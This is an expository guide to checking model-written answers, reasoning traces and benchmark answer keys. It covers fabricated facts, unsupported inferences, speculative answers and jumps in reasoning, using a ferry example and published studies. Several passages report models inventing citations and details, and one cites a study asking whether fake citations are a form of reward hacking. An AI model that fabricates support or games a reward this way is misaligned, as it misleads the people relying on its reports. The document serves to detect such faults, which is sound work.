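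People seem to need explicit instructions to check references. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars assessed model answers about research literature. At first they rarely noticed invented citation details, and one did only because their own name was wrong. After the researchers supplied a list of error types, five experts found such details. The group was small, but giving reviewers such instructions takes almost no effort.

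### Real quotations that do not support the claim

A quotation can pass every matching test and still be poor evidence. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on real conversations, contains 18,983 references to messages, all of which exist. *RealCompanion* calls this "a weaker property than correctness" in its documentation. The references mainly help anyone who disputes an annotation find the exact message and argue from it.

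*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the gap on clinical claims. Models supported their claims with verbatim quotations, a program removed quotations that failed the verbatim check, and another model judged whether the remaining quotations supported the claims:

| Model | Supported, strict standard | Supported, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 99.8% |
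| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.4% | 99.5% |

The large difference between the columns suggests that most of these quotations are relevant but support only part of the claim. For GPT-5.4 mini, strict support fell from 77.2 percent for claims under 25 words to 51.5 percent for claims of 35 words or more. This is consistent with longer claims containing more details that need support. GPT-5 mini showed almost no decline.

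Wrong page references are hard to catch when the page is about the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) replaced the cited pages of court decisions with other pages from the same case and asked models to find the bad citations. Without an added grounding step, which the study also tested, no model found more than 61 percent of them. GPT-4o found the most, but it also rejected 35 percent of the sound citations. The models tended to accept a page on the same dispute without checking whether it contained the exact proposition. Most of these examples included verbatim quotations, so searching the cited page for the quoted words would probably have exposed many of the substitutions.

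### Recording the passage and the correction

Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, developed an early scheme that combines these checks. It covers about 12,000 sentences from 4,300 model answers to questions about people, places, things and events. For each sentence, the annotator:

1. finds the fragment of the reference document that bears on it;
2. labels it as supported, contradictory, unverifiable or containing no fact;
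3. writes a correction if it is contradictory or unverifiable.

To write a correction, the annotator has to state exactly what is wrong, and a second person can check it. One answer about the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam credits him with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The annotator marks this as contradictory and substitutes "On the division of a quadrant of a circle", a title from the reference document. The answer also credits him with contributions to the decimal system, which the annotator marks as unverifiable and deletes.

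The label for the book title is debatable. The document introduces its list of Khayyam's surviving works with "include", so the list may be incomplete, and a strict reader would call the extra title unverifiable. The correction assumes that the extra title refers to the quadrant treatise. For a benchmark builder, the title is a fabricated fact under either label, but the label affects the repair. The builder could keep the claim by substituting the real title, but would have to remove it if it is unverifiable.

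Annotating an answer entirely by hand took about 20 minutes, which would come to more than 1,400 hours for the whole collection, so Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the annotations and people revise them. The model's labels matched the human ones for 90 percent of supported sentences, 84 percent of contradictory ones and 76 percent of unverifiable ones. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and they may be too high if the people revising the drafts tended to accept them.

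Ji and colleagues also found that faults cluster: in English, 58.5 percent of sentences were faulty when an earlier sentence in the same answer was, compared with 14.6 percent otherwise. They conclude that errors accumulate through an answer, but much of the difference could come from how they built the collection. For each question, one model wrote an answer with the reference document and a weaker model wrote another without it. About 9 percent of the first model's English sentences were faulty, compared with 57 percent of the second's, so a faulty sentence suggests that the weaker model wrote the answer. Even if faults were independent within each model's answers, the second sentence would be faulty about 51 percent of the time when the first was faulty, and about 24 percent when it wasn't. Under either explanation, a checker who finds one fabricated fact in a trace has good reason to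 check the rest more closely.

### Showing that something is absent

The match rate for unverifiable sentences is low because any checker has to rule out the entire document to show that a claim has no support, whereas one passage is enough to show that it has some. A search may miss a supporting passage that uses another name for the same thing, or a figure that is in a footnote or a scanned table.

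Ji and colleagues dealt with this by widening the search. They first gave GPT-4 about 400 tokens of the English reference document, chosen for their similarity to the sentence. If it found no evidence, they gave it a window six times as long, and people handled the remaining cases. Even the wider window, about 2,400 tokens, would cover only around 1 percent of an average XL-DocBench document, so a failed search would be little reason to think the other 99 percent contained no evidence.

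*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in checking citations. Researchers looked up 40,840 model-written citations in scholarly and legal databases but had no access key for one of the databases. A missing database can make a real citation look invented or unverifiable, but it can't make an invented one look real. Incomplete searches of a long document likewise exaggerate the number of fabricated facts, provided the passages they do find are judged correctly.

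Readers make the opposite mistake when a claim sounds right, and accept it even though the text doesn't support it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A model proposed possible errors, people judged them, and 128 of the summaries turned out to contain unsupported claims. Models have a similar weakness. When the team tested four models from 2024, the most common kind of error they missed was a true detail from outside the text. Annotators then replaced such details with false ones, for example by changing London to another British city, and the checking caught 88.1 percent of them. Some of that improvement may be chance, because the test used only details that a model had already missed once. But the size of the change suggests that these models were partly judging whether a claim was true rather than whether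 the text contained it. The same confusion can arise with famous books that a model memorized in training.

A checker can reduce both kinds of error by separating "not found" from "contradicted" in its verdicts and recording which terms it searched for and in which sections. The builder can then ask the drafting model for a passage that supports the claim, and drop the claim if the model cannot supply one. This will discard some sound claims whose evidence is hard to find, but when the model can draft another item in minutes, losing them usually does less harm than leaving a fabricated fact in the answer key.

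## Unsupported inference and speculation

Searching the ferry text for the red suitcase in T1 shows that it is unsupported, because none of the four sentences mentions luggage. Searching doesn't catch the error in T3, "She therefore crossed without a ticket", because the facts behind it are in the text. Mara arrived half an hour after the ticket office closed, and her coat turned up in the second-class cabin, but these facts don't establish that she had no ticket.

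That makes T3 an *unsupported inference*. A fabricated fact such as the suitcase isn't based on any statement in the text, so a checker can only delete it. With T3, the checker can keep the statements about the office and the coat and withdraw only the conclusion, for instance by writing that the text does not say whether Mara crossed.

### Conclusions that a text supports without stating them

Many sound inferences are not stated in the text either. For example, no sentence states that the ferry was still at Harwick when Mara reached the quay, but this follows from S1 and S3, because half past five comes before six. An implicit inference like this is legitimate because the text rules out the alternatives. T3 is unsupported because the text allows at least one alternative, which is that Mara may have bought her ticket on Saturday.

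What counts as unsupported depends on the standard of support the builder chooses, and published instructions mostly use the ordinary reader's. In its instructions for judging summaries of novels, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) counts both reasonable conclusions and clearly implied information as faithful. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, distinguish strong from weak implication and call a claim fully supported if a careful reader would naturally infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. In one of their examples, a man never calls mentorship programmes important but speaks with evident passion about his attempts to set them up. They expect a careful reader to conclude that he stresses the programmes' importance.

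Words such as "reasonable" and "naturally" leave annotators to judge hard cases by feel. T3 makes a good story, and a reader who pictures Mara slipping aboard at the last minute may well find it natural.

### Open questions and similar defects

Speculative answers come from questions that the source text leaves open. Three other defects resemble the open question but need different repairs:

| Question | Example | What the text offers | Repair |
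|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Did Mara cross that evening? | Some evidence, but not enough to settle it | Store "the text does not say", or drop the item |
| Unanswerable | What did a ticket cost? | Nothing | The same |
| Subjective | Was Mara careless to come at half past five? | The facts, but no measure of carelessness | Ask about the facts, or about a judgement that someone in the text makes |
| Ambiguous | Was Mara late? | Yes for the office, no for the ferry | Specify "late for what" |

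Many people call the first two kinds of question unanswerable, but it is useful to separate them because they lead a drafting model into different faults. To answer the question about the fare, a model has to make up a number, and a checker can see that the number isn't in the source text. The answer "yes, she crossed" is harder to catch because the model can cite the coat as evidence.

A text may also state that a matter is undecided. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation in which someone says the group never settled on a timeout for its software. If the question is which timeout they chose, "none" is a grounded answer, and a checker should not confuse this case with a conversation that never mentions timeouts. In either case, the checker has to make sure that nothing later in the document settles the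 matter. A fifth sentence in which the purser punches Mara's ticket at seven would settle the open question about her crossing, and in a long document that sentence might be 200 pages away.

Benchmark builders try to exclude questions that require unsupported inference. The drafting prompt of *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built on full-length novels, asks for objective questions answerable from the book's text alone. Chen and colleagues ban unverifiable inference but allow questions that depend on implicit clues. The drafting model may break these rules without flagging it, so annotators need a way to detect violations.

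### Tests that annotators can apply

The simplest test is to point to the lines in the source that support the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, who checked answers about news stories, had to paste at least one direct quotation for every claim they accepted or rejected. If a claim had several parts, the quotations together had to support all of them. They also applied the "according to" test, with the news articles as the source.

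A hurried annotator could easily fill in the evidence column for T3, citing S4 for the crossing and S2 and S3 for the missing ticket. The test works better if the annotator also writes down what each quotation establishes. S4 establishes where the coat was, and S2 and S3 establish that Mara could not buy a ticket once she had arrived. None of these quotations shows that she was on board or that she didn't already have a ticket.

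A more demanding test is to build a rival answer, an account of events that fits every line of the text but makes the conclusion false. One rival to T3 is that Mara bought a ticket on Saturday and used it on Sunday, which would make "without a ticket" false. Another is that she left her coat on the ferry during an earlier trip and did not sail that evening, which would make "crossed" false. Both rivals fit S1 to S4.

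The reference answer "no" also has a rival, in which the clerk stays late, so the test needs a limit. The annotator should count only rivals that an ordinary reader would accept without an explanation. Such a reader would accept that someone bought a ticket a day early, but would want to know why an office stayed open past its closing time. Without this limit, the test would reject every answer that the text does not strictly entail.

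The rival test is reconstructed from the possible-worlds definition of entailment and is not a procedure in Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines. Their closest instruction is to ask what must be true for the entire claim to be true. For T3, Mara must have boarded and must not have bought a ticket earlier, but the text contains neither premise. The rival test also depends on the annotator's imagination, so failing to find a rival does not show that none exists. A builder could have a model propose several rivals and a person compare each one with the text.

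The builder can also give the question to a second reader who has not seen the reference answer. For T3, a neutral version would be "Did Mara cross that evening, and if so, did she have a ticket?" Asking "Why did Mara cross without a ticket?" would assume the conclusion. The reader must be free to reply that the text does not say, which is the correct answer for T3.

Published practice covers part of this test. Reviewers for LongBench v2 tried each question before judging it with the annotator's answer. Chen and colleagues have two annotators review each item independently, but both see the stored answer. Using a blind reader to detect speculation, with "the text does not say" as an explicit option, is a reconstruction. A mismatch is more informative than a match, because a reader who guesses on a yes-or-no question will match the stored answer half the time. Two readers may also imagine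 the same story about Mara.

The last test is to compare hedges. If a report states that a company may cut jobs and the reference answer states that it will, the drafter has dropped a hedge. Metropolitansky and Larson include such a rule in a prompt for a model, though not in their instructions to annotators. Under their rule, the model must not turn a sentence about *potential* advances in clean energy into one about advances. This test misses T3 because the ferry text contains nothing about the crossing, so the annotator has no hedge to compare.

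### Speculative answers in LoCoMo

LoCoMo, the conversation benchmark whose answer key includes an unsupported mention of a Ferrari, also contains speculative answers. Petrov and colleagues print two of them alongside the lines that the benchmark cites as evidence.

One question asks what John's financial status might be, and the reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only cited evidence is John's remark to Maria that his children "have so much and others don't" and that they need to do something about it. He doesn't mention income or property. A father on a modest wage who had just met homeless families could say the same. The word "might" makes the item worse because the question asks only for a possible status, and the remark is compatible with nearly all of them.

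The other question asks whether Caroline would be likely to have Dr. Seuss books on her bookshelf. The reference answer is yes, because she collects classic children's books. In the cited line, she says she has lots of children's books, including classics, stories from different cultures and educational books. Stating that she owns Dr. Seuss books would be speculation, but this item is easier to defend because it asks only what is likely, and a reader who knows that Dr. Seuss wrote children's classics has some reason to say yes. The item still lacks a rule for how probable something must be to count as likely.

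Petrov and colleagues object that both items are reasoning tasks presented as memory tasks. They have an interest in the complaint, because their company, xmemory, develops a system for storing exact facts and they propose a benchmark that requires little or no reasoning. But anyone can check the complaint by comparing the printed questions with the printed lines.

Their objection combines two problems that call for different responses. If a builder reports a score as a measure of memory, items that require much inference don't belong in the benchmark, even if the inference is sound. If the text does not support the inference, the answer key is bad whatever the benchmark measures. Caroline's item mainly has the first problem, and John's has both. A builder could fix John's item by asking how he compares his children with others, since his remark answers that question.

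### Checking claim by claim

Checking a long answer or trace claim by claim means splitting it into single claims, restoring the context each one needs, and then testing each against the source text.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 carry out the first two steps on summaries of whole books. Each claim had to make sense without the rest of the summary, use names instead of pronouns and, where possible, keep its time, place and cause. The researchers compared 100 random claims with the summaries and could trace every one, with nothing added or incorrect. Of 371 summary sentences, 3.8 percent had no matching claim, and most of these were generic remarks about danger and intrigue.

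Splitting can lose the link between two parts. If a program splits T3 into "Mara crossed" and "Mara had no ticket", it drops the word "therefore" and the claim that the conclusion follows from her late arrival. In *FABLES*, one summary stated that a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend became a suspect because the murders were meticulous. A reader rejected the claim because he became a suspect for having abused her. If the claim were split into "he became a suspect" and "the murders were meticulous", both parts could pass while the false reason went unchecked. This is presumably why the instruction to keep causes matters.

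Some losses are deliberate. In their prompt, Metropolitansky and Larson tell the model to leave out words such as "significant" and "extensive", which nobody can verify. In their example of a chief executive's "frequent emphasis" on solar and wind energy, the parts omit "frequent", so every part might pass even if the executive raised the subject only once in ten years.

Splitting a sentence can also add meaning that the original lacks. The same example splits the executive's contribution to the acceptance of solar and wind energy into two claims, which seems harmless. But a program that splits "Mara and her brother carried the trunk aboard together" in the same way will produce "Mara carried the trunk aboard", which may be false. Restoring context is risky too. If a model expands "the second-class cabin" in S4 to "the second-class cabin of the ferry on which Mara crossed", it moves the conclusion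 of T3 into a premise, where a checker may take it for background.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can bring out ones that a reader would miss. Metropolitansky and Larson's instructions use the example "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population". Annotators have to check that India became the largest, that this happened as of 2021, and that China was the largest before. The third claim is easy to miss because it is only implied by the verb "overtook".

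Their program lists a claim's parts to guide the search for evidence but gives its verdict on the whole claim. This seems safer for solution traces too, because a checker who has confirmed every part still has to check the words that join them.

### What readers of whole novels found

Checking an inference about a novel requires someone who knows the whole book, and paying people to read long novels is expensive. Kim and colleagues avoided this cost by hiring 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The 26 books, nearly all of them novels, averaged 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book, and the readers labelled the resulting 3,158 claims as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, and the whole collection cost $5,200.

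The readers accepted between 69 percent of a model's claims (Mixtral) and 91 percent (Claude 3 Opus). These models date from early 2024 or before, so the rates are history. The analysis of the faults has aged better. Kim and colleagues set aside 42 unclear cases and sorted the other 205 unfaithful claims by what it took to reject them:

| What the rejection needed | Share | Claim in the summary | Reader's reason |
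|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect reasoning | 50.2% | A man stirs up tension with a palace server | The scene shows only protectiveness |
| A direct statement | 36.8% | Two characters had a brief affair | The book states that they are married |
| The reader's own judgement | 7.2% | A character is torn about confronting his past | He makes no real effort to confront it |
| Information from outside | 5.7% | The book is the first in its series | It is the second, though the book does not say so |

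The 50.2 percent figure describes the work needed to reject a claim, not the rate of unsupported inference, and some claims in that group may simply contradict the plot. Still, for about half of the unfaithful claims, looking up a single sentence would not have been enough. The last row shows how easily a knowledgeable reader can rely on outside facts instead of the text. If the book never mentions its place in the series, a checker who follows NIST's rule against outside facts should label the claim "impossible to verify", not "unfaithful".

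The readers also found it hard to quote evidence for their labels. In the analysis of unfaithful claims, their quotations covered every part of their reasoning only 51.6 percent of the time, often because the book contained nothing to quote for or against the claim. Some readers had trouble with claims about themes or style because the only complete citation would have been the whole book. Someone who later checks a label from its quotations alone may therefore be unable to tell whether the reader was right.

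For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read them. The two readers of each book gave the same label to 91.3 percent of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. Those figures imply about 77 percent agreement by chance alone. Readers agreed with themselves more often than with each other. In five books, 46 claims from the first summary reappeared in different words in the last, and the reader always gave both versions of a claim the same label. The readers were clearly not choosing labels at random, though with a sample of 46, the true rate of inconsistency could still be as high as 6 percent.

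Metropolitansky and Larson later generated new summaries for 22 of the books and labelled 734 claims, of which 14 percent lacked full support. At one setting, their automated checker found 71 percent of the unsupported claims, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. A more sensitive setting found 87 percent, but more than half of its alarms were false. *LongNovel* (2026), a more recent benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of novels, likewise requires checkers to compare evidence across chapters.

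### How much inference test sets demand

A builder who wants a program to catch faults like T3 will probably look at its score on a standard test set. LLM-AggreFact, a common choice, combines nine datasets of claims paired with documents, with each claim labelled as supported or unsupported. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied the kind of reasoning needed to label these claims correctly.

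Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the stored label. They read 1,000 of these traces and identified six strategies. The most common by far was finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, although about half of the examples in AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, required it. Step-by-step checking appeared in at most about 0.9 percent of the examples in any dataset. They conclude that a high score mainly shows that a program can find and match the relevant text.

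Their method probably overstates how easy the examples are. They dropped every case in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, about a fifth of the collection, and hard inferences are likely to be over-represented among those cases. The traces also show how one model justified its verdicts, which is not always the reasoning the examples required. Their "step-by-step" category covers only procedural or sequential claims. In the printed example, the model just checks that the passage contains every element of a recipe instruction. The ferry answer combines three sentences, so it would count as synthesis.

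A program that looks for matching passages will find one for every part of T3. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small verifier on the traces, and its most frequent error on LLM-AggreFact was to accept a claim because the claim's wording resembled the document's, an error that lets T3 through. On scientific claims, it more often made the opposite error of rejecting a claim because the document did not spell out every component, which would lead it to reject the sound reference answer.

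Some of the stored labels are open to dispute. In one printed example, the claim is that reviewers praised a restaurant's fresh, high-quality ingredients, such as shrimp. The model accepted the claim, in line with the stored label, partly because a reviewer had mentioned shrimp that "you could really sink your teeth into". That phrase might equally describe the size of the shrimp. A checker tuned to labels like this one will learn to accept inferences that a stricter annotator would reject.

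### What disagreement shows

When two annotators label a claim differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or the text may allow both labels. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) stresses the second possibility. It cites *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) among the studies showing that judgements of entailment are highly subjective. Its own annotators, who worked on short stories, often had legitimate reasons for opposite labels. One summary mentioned an alien abduction where the story had only "strange" figures. Many readers accepted "aliens" as obvious, and others correctly pointed out that the story never uses the word.

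When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the claims their annotators disagreed on, they attributed some of the disputes to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in reading. The annotators could mark any label as uncertain, without penalty. Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 across all claims, the same value that Jacovi and colleagues report for factual steps in reasoning chains. It was 0.68 for the 56 percent of claims that no annotator marked as uncertain, and 0.38 for the rest. An "uncertain" box adds almost no work, and a benchmark builder can use it to decide which items to examine first.

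The number of annotators also matters. Suppose that 10 percent of claims are open, that annotators split evenly on those, and that each annotator mislabels one clear claim in 20 by accident. Two annotators will disagree on half of the open claims and 9.5 percent of the clear ones. Because clear claims are nine times as common, only about 37 percent of all disagreements will concern open claims. Five annotators will split three to two on 62.5 percent of the open claims but only 2.3 percent of the clear ones, so about 75 percent of such splits will concern open claims. A single dissent is therefore weak evidence that a claim is open, but a near-even split among five careful people is a good sign that the text or the wording leaves room for both labels.

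The surest way to find the cause of a disagreement is to ask the annotators for their reasons. For example, an annotator might answer "yes" to the original ferry question because many ferries sell tickets on board. This annotator should withdraw the label when shown the words "the only place that sells tickets" in S2, so the disagreement came from careless reading. With T3, one annotator may insist that Mara crossed while another suggests that she left the coat behind on an earlier trip. Neither can cite a line that refutes the other, so the text does not settle whether she crossed.

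Unanimity does not rule out speculation either: five annotators who all imagine Mara as a stowaway will agree on T3.

### Dropping, rewriting or accepting several answers

A builder who has ruled out carelessness can drop the disputed item, rewrite it or accept more than one answer. The choice should depend on where the uncertainty comes from.

Rewriting is best when the wording causes the dispute. Subbiah and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims in their story summaries into four types: wording with more than one reading, small assumed details, missing causes, and statements that make explicit what the author had left open. The first type was the most common and the last the rarest, so most of the ambiguity came from the summaries, not the stories. Human-written summaries contain such claims too. All three annotators agreed on 76 percent of the claims in human-written summaries and 73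 percent in model-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrote ambiguous claims to match the story more closely. Annotators were unanimous on 36 percent of the original claims and 57 percent of the rewritten ones. Part of this gain arose because the labels became more one-sided, which raises agreement by chance. If the annotators used only two labels, the published percentages imply a kappa of at most about 0.13 before rewriting and 0.24 after it. The clearer benefit is that the share of claims that at least two of three annotators accepted as faithful rose from 20 to 89 percent. This result is also more useful to a benchmark builder, who needs claims that the text supports.

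T3 can be rewritten in the same way: "Mara came too late to buy a ticket at the office, and her coat was later in the second-class cabin." Every annotator should accept this, but it no longer states whether she crossed. If that was the item's question, the builder has to change the question, store "the text does not say" as the answer, or drop the item. Storing that answer is fair only if the instructions tell the tested systems that it is allowed.

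Accepting several answers works when the text supports more than one. If a builder asks for a reason Mara could not buy a ticket at half past five, both "the office had closed" and "nowhere else sold them" deserve credit, and "she had no money" still fails. Accepting several answers does not work for a yes-or-no question that the text leaves unanswered, because accepting both "yes" and "no" gives every system the point.

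Metropolitansky and Larson suggest recording the distribution of annotators' labels as well as the single label. A benchmark builder could go further and score each answer by the share of readers who chose it, giving 0.6 for "yes" if three of five did. This score would measure how closely a system's guesses resemble those of five particular readers. That may be useful in a study of interpretation, but in a reading-comprehension benchmark it would reward speculation that many readers shared.

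## Jumps in reasoning

A *jump in reasoning* is a step that does not follow from what comes before it in the trace. Step T2 of the ferry trace, that Mara is too late for a ticket, is a jump because the trace never includes the office's closing time.

A checker who finds such a step should look for the missing premise in the source text. The premise missing for T2 is in S2, so that step can be repaired. A careful checker would also add the day from S1, because S2 concerns Sundays and T1 doesn't mention the day. T3 is an unsupported inference because the source text doesn't contain its missing premise.

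*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) includes real examples of both kinds, from questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages. One question asks which of two films, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*, had the director who died earlier. The model's first step gives the date of Chester Withey's death. The date matches the cited passage, but nothing in the trace has yet connected Withey with either film. Another passage identifies him as the director of *Her Honor, the Governor*, so one extra step repairs the jump. The model, which was checking its own work, accepted the first step as it was and eventually answered "Chester Withey" instead of naming a film.

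The second question asks for which film Lauren Bacall's spouse won his only Oscar. The passages state that Humphrey Bogart won for *The African Queen* and that he and Bacall starred in a radio series together, but not that they were married. Many readers could supply that premise from memory, but a checker may not add it, because it is a fact about two particular people rather than general knowledge of the language or the world. The stored answer is right about Bogart, but the passages do not support it.

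### Ordinary compression and the size of a step

All writers leave premises out. Even the repaired ferry trace omits the premises that half past five is later than five and that people cannot buy tickets at a closed office. Adding these would make the trace longer without making it safer. A rule that every premise must appear is also impossible to satisfy, because someone can always ask for the further premise that the stated ones are sufficient.

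Leaving out a premise is therefore a fault only if the checker is not allowed to supply it. As in judging support, the checker may supply word meanings, arithmetic and common customs, but the trace has to state facts about particular people, places and events, such as the closing time of the Harwick office.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this distinction with two short solutions. In the first, the premises are that Taco Bell has thousands of restaurants and Roy Rogers has fewer than 500, and the conclusion is that more people go in and out of Taco Bell each year. They mark this solution correct, although it omits the premise that a much larger chain has more customers. In the second, the premises are that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and the conclusion is that a black widow would have a use for peaches. They mark this as a logical error because no common knowledge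 connects the two facts with the conclusion.

A step is small enough to check when the checker can list its premises and judge at one sitting whether they suffice. Kwon and colleagues turn this into a rule in their prompts. A factual step takes one fact from one passage and names the passage. A logical step makes one comparison, calculation or inference from earlier steps and takes nothing new from the text. Under these rules the ferry trace might read:

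1. The ferry left on Sunday evening (S1).
2. Mara reached the quay at half past five that evening (S3).
3. The harbour office, the only place that sells tickets, closes at five on Sundays (S2).
4. The office had therefore closed when she arrived (steps 1, 2 and 3).
5. So she could no longer buy a ticket (steps 3 and 4).

A checker can now check each of the first three steps against a single sentence, and each of the last two against the steps it lists. The original T2 would stand out at once because it could list only T1. But smaller steps also mean more steps to check, which takes time. Splitting step 4 into a comparison of two clock times and a remark about closed offices would add work without exposing any likely error.

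### Step-by-step checking in REVEAL

In 2024, Jacovi and colleagues published an early and thorough protocol for checking steps by hand, along with REVEAL, a collection of solutions they had labelled with it. They took questions from four existing datasets. The questions asked for a yes or no that depends on several facts, a name that takes two look-ups to find, a judgement of whether a sentence about sport was plausible, or an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models of the time wrote solutions, and a program treated each sentence as a step. The questions had no source text, so a search program fetched three Wikipedia paragraphs for each factual step.

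Annotators then judged each step in up to four ways:

1. **Relevance.** Does the step help to answer the question?
2. **Type.** Does it bring in a fact, draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, or do both?
3. **Attribution**, for factual content. Does a paragraph support the step fully, support it partly, contradict it, or leave it unsupported?
4. **Logic**, for inferences. Does the step follow from the question and the earlier steps?

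Jacovi and colleagues made attribution a separate task from the other judgements so that different people could do them, because they thought the two tasks required kinds of attention that interfere with each other. For attribution, an annotator compares one sentence closely with one paragraph and ignores the rest of the solution. For logic, the annotator looks for gaps in the whole argument and treats every stated fact as true. In their example, a solution gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct. Five annotators judged each solution in each task and wrote down their reasons.

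With S1 to S4 as evidence, the protocol would label T1 of the ferry trace partly supported, because S3 contains everything in T1 except the suitcase. It would label T2 logically incorrect. It would not judge the logic of T3, because REVEAL leaves the correctness of a logical step undefined if it follows an incorrect one. A checker using this protocol would therefore have to repair T2 and start again to find the unsupported inference.

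The part of REVEAL on which annotators mostly agreed contains 1,002 solutions with 3,360 steps. In 77.3 percent of the solutions, at least one step lacked full support from the paragraphs. In 18.5 percent, at least one step was logically incorrect. Only 200 solutions had neither fault, which implies that about 27 had only a logical error.

That small number doesn't show that checking the facts is enough, because the 77.3 percent partly reflects how well the search program found evidence. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed more knowledge or reasoning to confirm the step. With better evidence, fewer solutions would have failed the fact check, and more of the logical errors would have been in solutions that passed it.

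The 18.5 percent may also be too low as a count of jumps. The protocol defines a logical step as correct if it can be inferred from the previous steps, but the annotators' form asked whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps". T2 is consistent with T1, so an annotator who took the wording literally could have marked it correct. The label also doesn't record whether the missing premise exists anywhere, so it groups jumps with unsupported inferences. A benchmark builder who has a source text can separate them by adding a field to the form for the location of the missing premise.

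### Where annotators disagreed, and what a single verdict misses

Annotators agreed about as much on logical steps (alpha 0.46) as on factual ones (0.49). Jacovi and colleagues set aside a further 224 solutions (18 percent of the total) because each had at least one step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. When they looked for the causes, they found that the most common complications in the 199 disputed factual steps were world knowledge or general inference (26 percent) and unclear borders between the labels (24 percent). In the 52 disputed logical steps, the main complications were calculations or units (42 percent) and unclear references (31 percent).

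Logic had two labels, so if all five people chose a label, at least three had to agree. A logical step could be disputed only if some of them gave no verdict, for instance because they took the step to be purely factual. Attribution had four labels, so five verdicts could split two, two and one. The lower number of disputed logical steps therefore does not show that logic was easier to judge.

This kind of checking is slow. Each step took 300 to 600 seconds. If that is the time for one annotator, annotating 3,360 steps five times each would take 1,400 to 2,800 hours.

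Jacovi and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the work, and whether it helped them to go step by step. Each model first gave a single verdict on the whole solution. Then a program combined the model's verdicts on the separate steps and rejected the solution if any step failed. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones:

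| Model | Single verdict | Step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 39.4 | 58.1 | 18.7 |
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 | 14.5 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 41.5 | 54.4 | 12.9 |

The models are long out of date, but the difference is still strikingly large. About 80 percent of the solutions were incorrect, so a program that rejected every solution would have scored 44.4, higher than three of the four models scored when giving a single verdict.

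The gain came mainly from catching more of the faulty solutions, and it would be smaller where most traces are sound. A checker that wrongly rejects one sound step in twenty would reject about 26 percent of sound six-step traces, if its errors are independent. A builder should therefore review each step the checker rejects, which is possible only because the checker gives a separate verdict on each step.

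### SAFE and the order of the checks

SAFE applies step-by-step checking while a model is still writing. After each step, a second model compares the step with the passages and with the trace so far. If it finds an error, it names the type, explains the problem and tells the first model what to do next. The types are:

| Group | Error types | What is wrong with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Overthinking, inefficiency, off-topic, redundancy | It brings the trace no closer to the answer |
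| Attribution | Unsupported, contradictory, information miss | It misreports what the passages contain |
| Attribution | Premature attribution | It uses a fact about something that the trace has not yet connected with the question |
| Logical | Logical fallacy | It does not follow from earlier steps |
| Final answer | Wrong conclusion | The answer does not match the steps |

A jump here can be a premature attribution, like the date of Withey's death, or a logical fallacy, like T2. The checking model's feedback on T2 would probably be that the writer should first get the closing time from S2.

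SAFE would diagnose the other two ferry steps poorly, because it tests whether a step is useful before it tests whether the step is true, and it stops at the first error. It would label a separate step about the red suitcase as off-topic without showing that the suitcase was invented. It would probably label T3 as overthinking, because the repaired T2 already answers the question. This order makes sense in a system built only to reach an answer, since a useless step must be removed whether or not it is true. But a benchmark builder needs to know about the invention, because one fabricated fact is a reason to examine the rest of the trace more closely. It would be better to record every fault in a step.

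The order also affects a finding in *SAFE*. Of the errors detected, 64.1 percent were procedural, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that many failures come from badly structured reasoning rather than missing facts. But a step that is both useless and false counts as procedural, so the share of steps whose only fault was structural may be lower.

Checking each step raised average accuracy from 76.7 to 85.6 percent across three benchmarks and five small or medium-sized models. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.2 percent. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained about three points each on 300 questions, which could be chance. These gains in final-answer accuracy suggest that many of the corrected steps mattered, but they don't measure how many faulty steps the checking model missed.

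Kwon and colleagues also looked for missing premises in the benchmarks themselves. A program reduced each item's supporting passages to simple facts and searched for a connected path from the question to the reference answer. It found none for 3 percent of the validation items in HotpotQA, 7 percent in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14 percent in MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. The flagged items included the question about Bacall's spouse. Some flagged items were sound, including one that only required comparing the birth years of two directors, so these percentages are not exact error rates. Someone would have to read each flagged item before dropping it.

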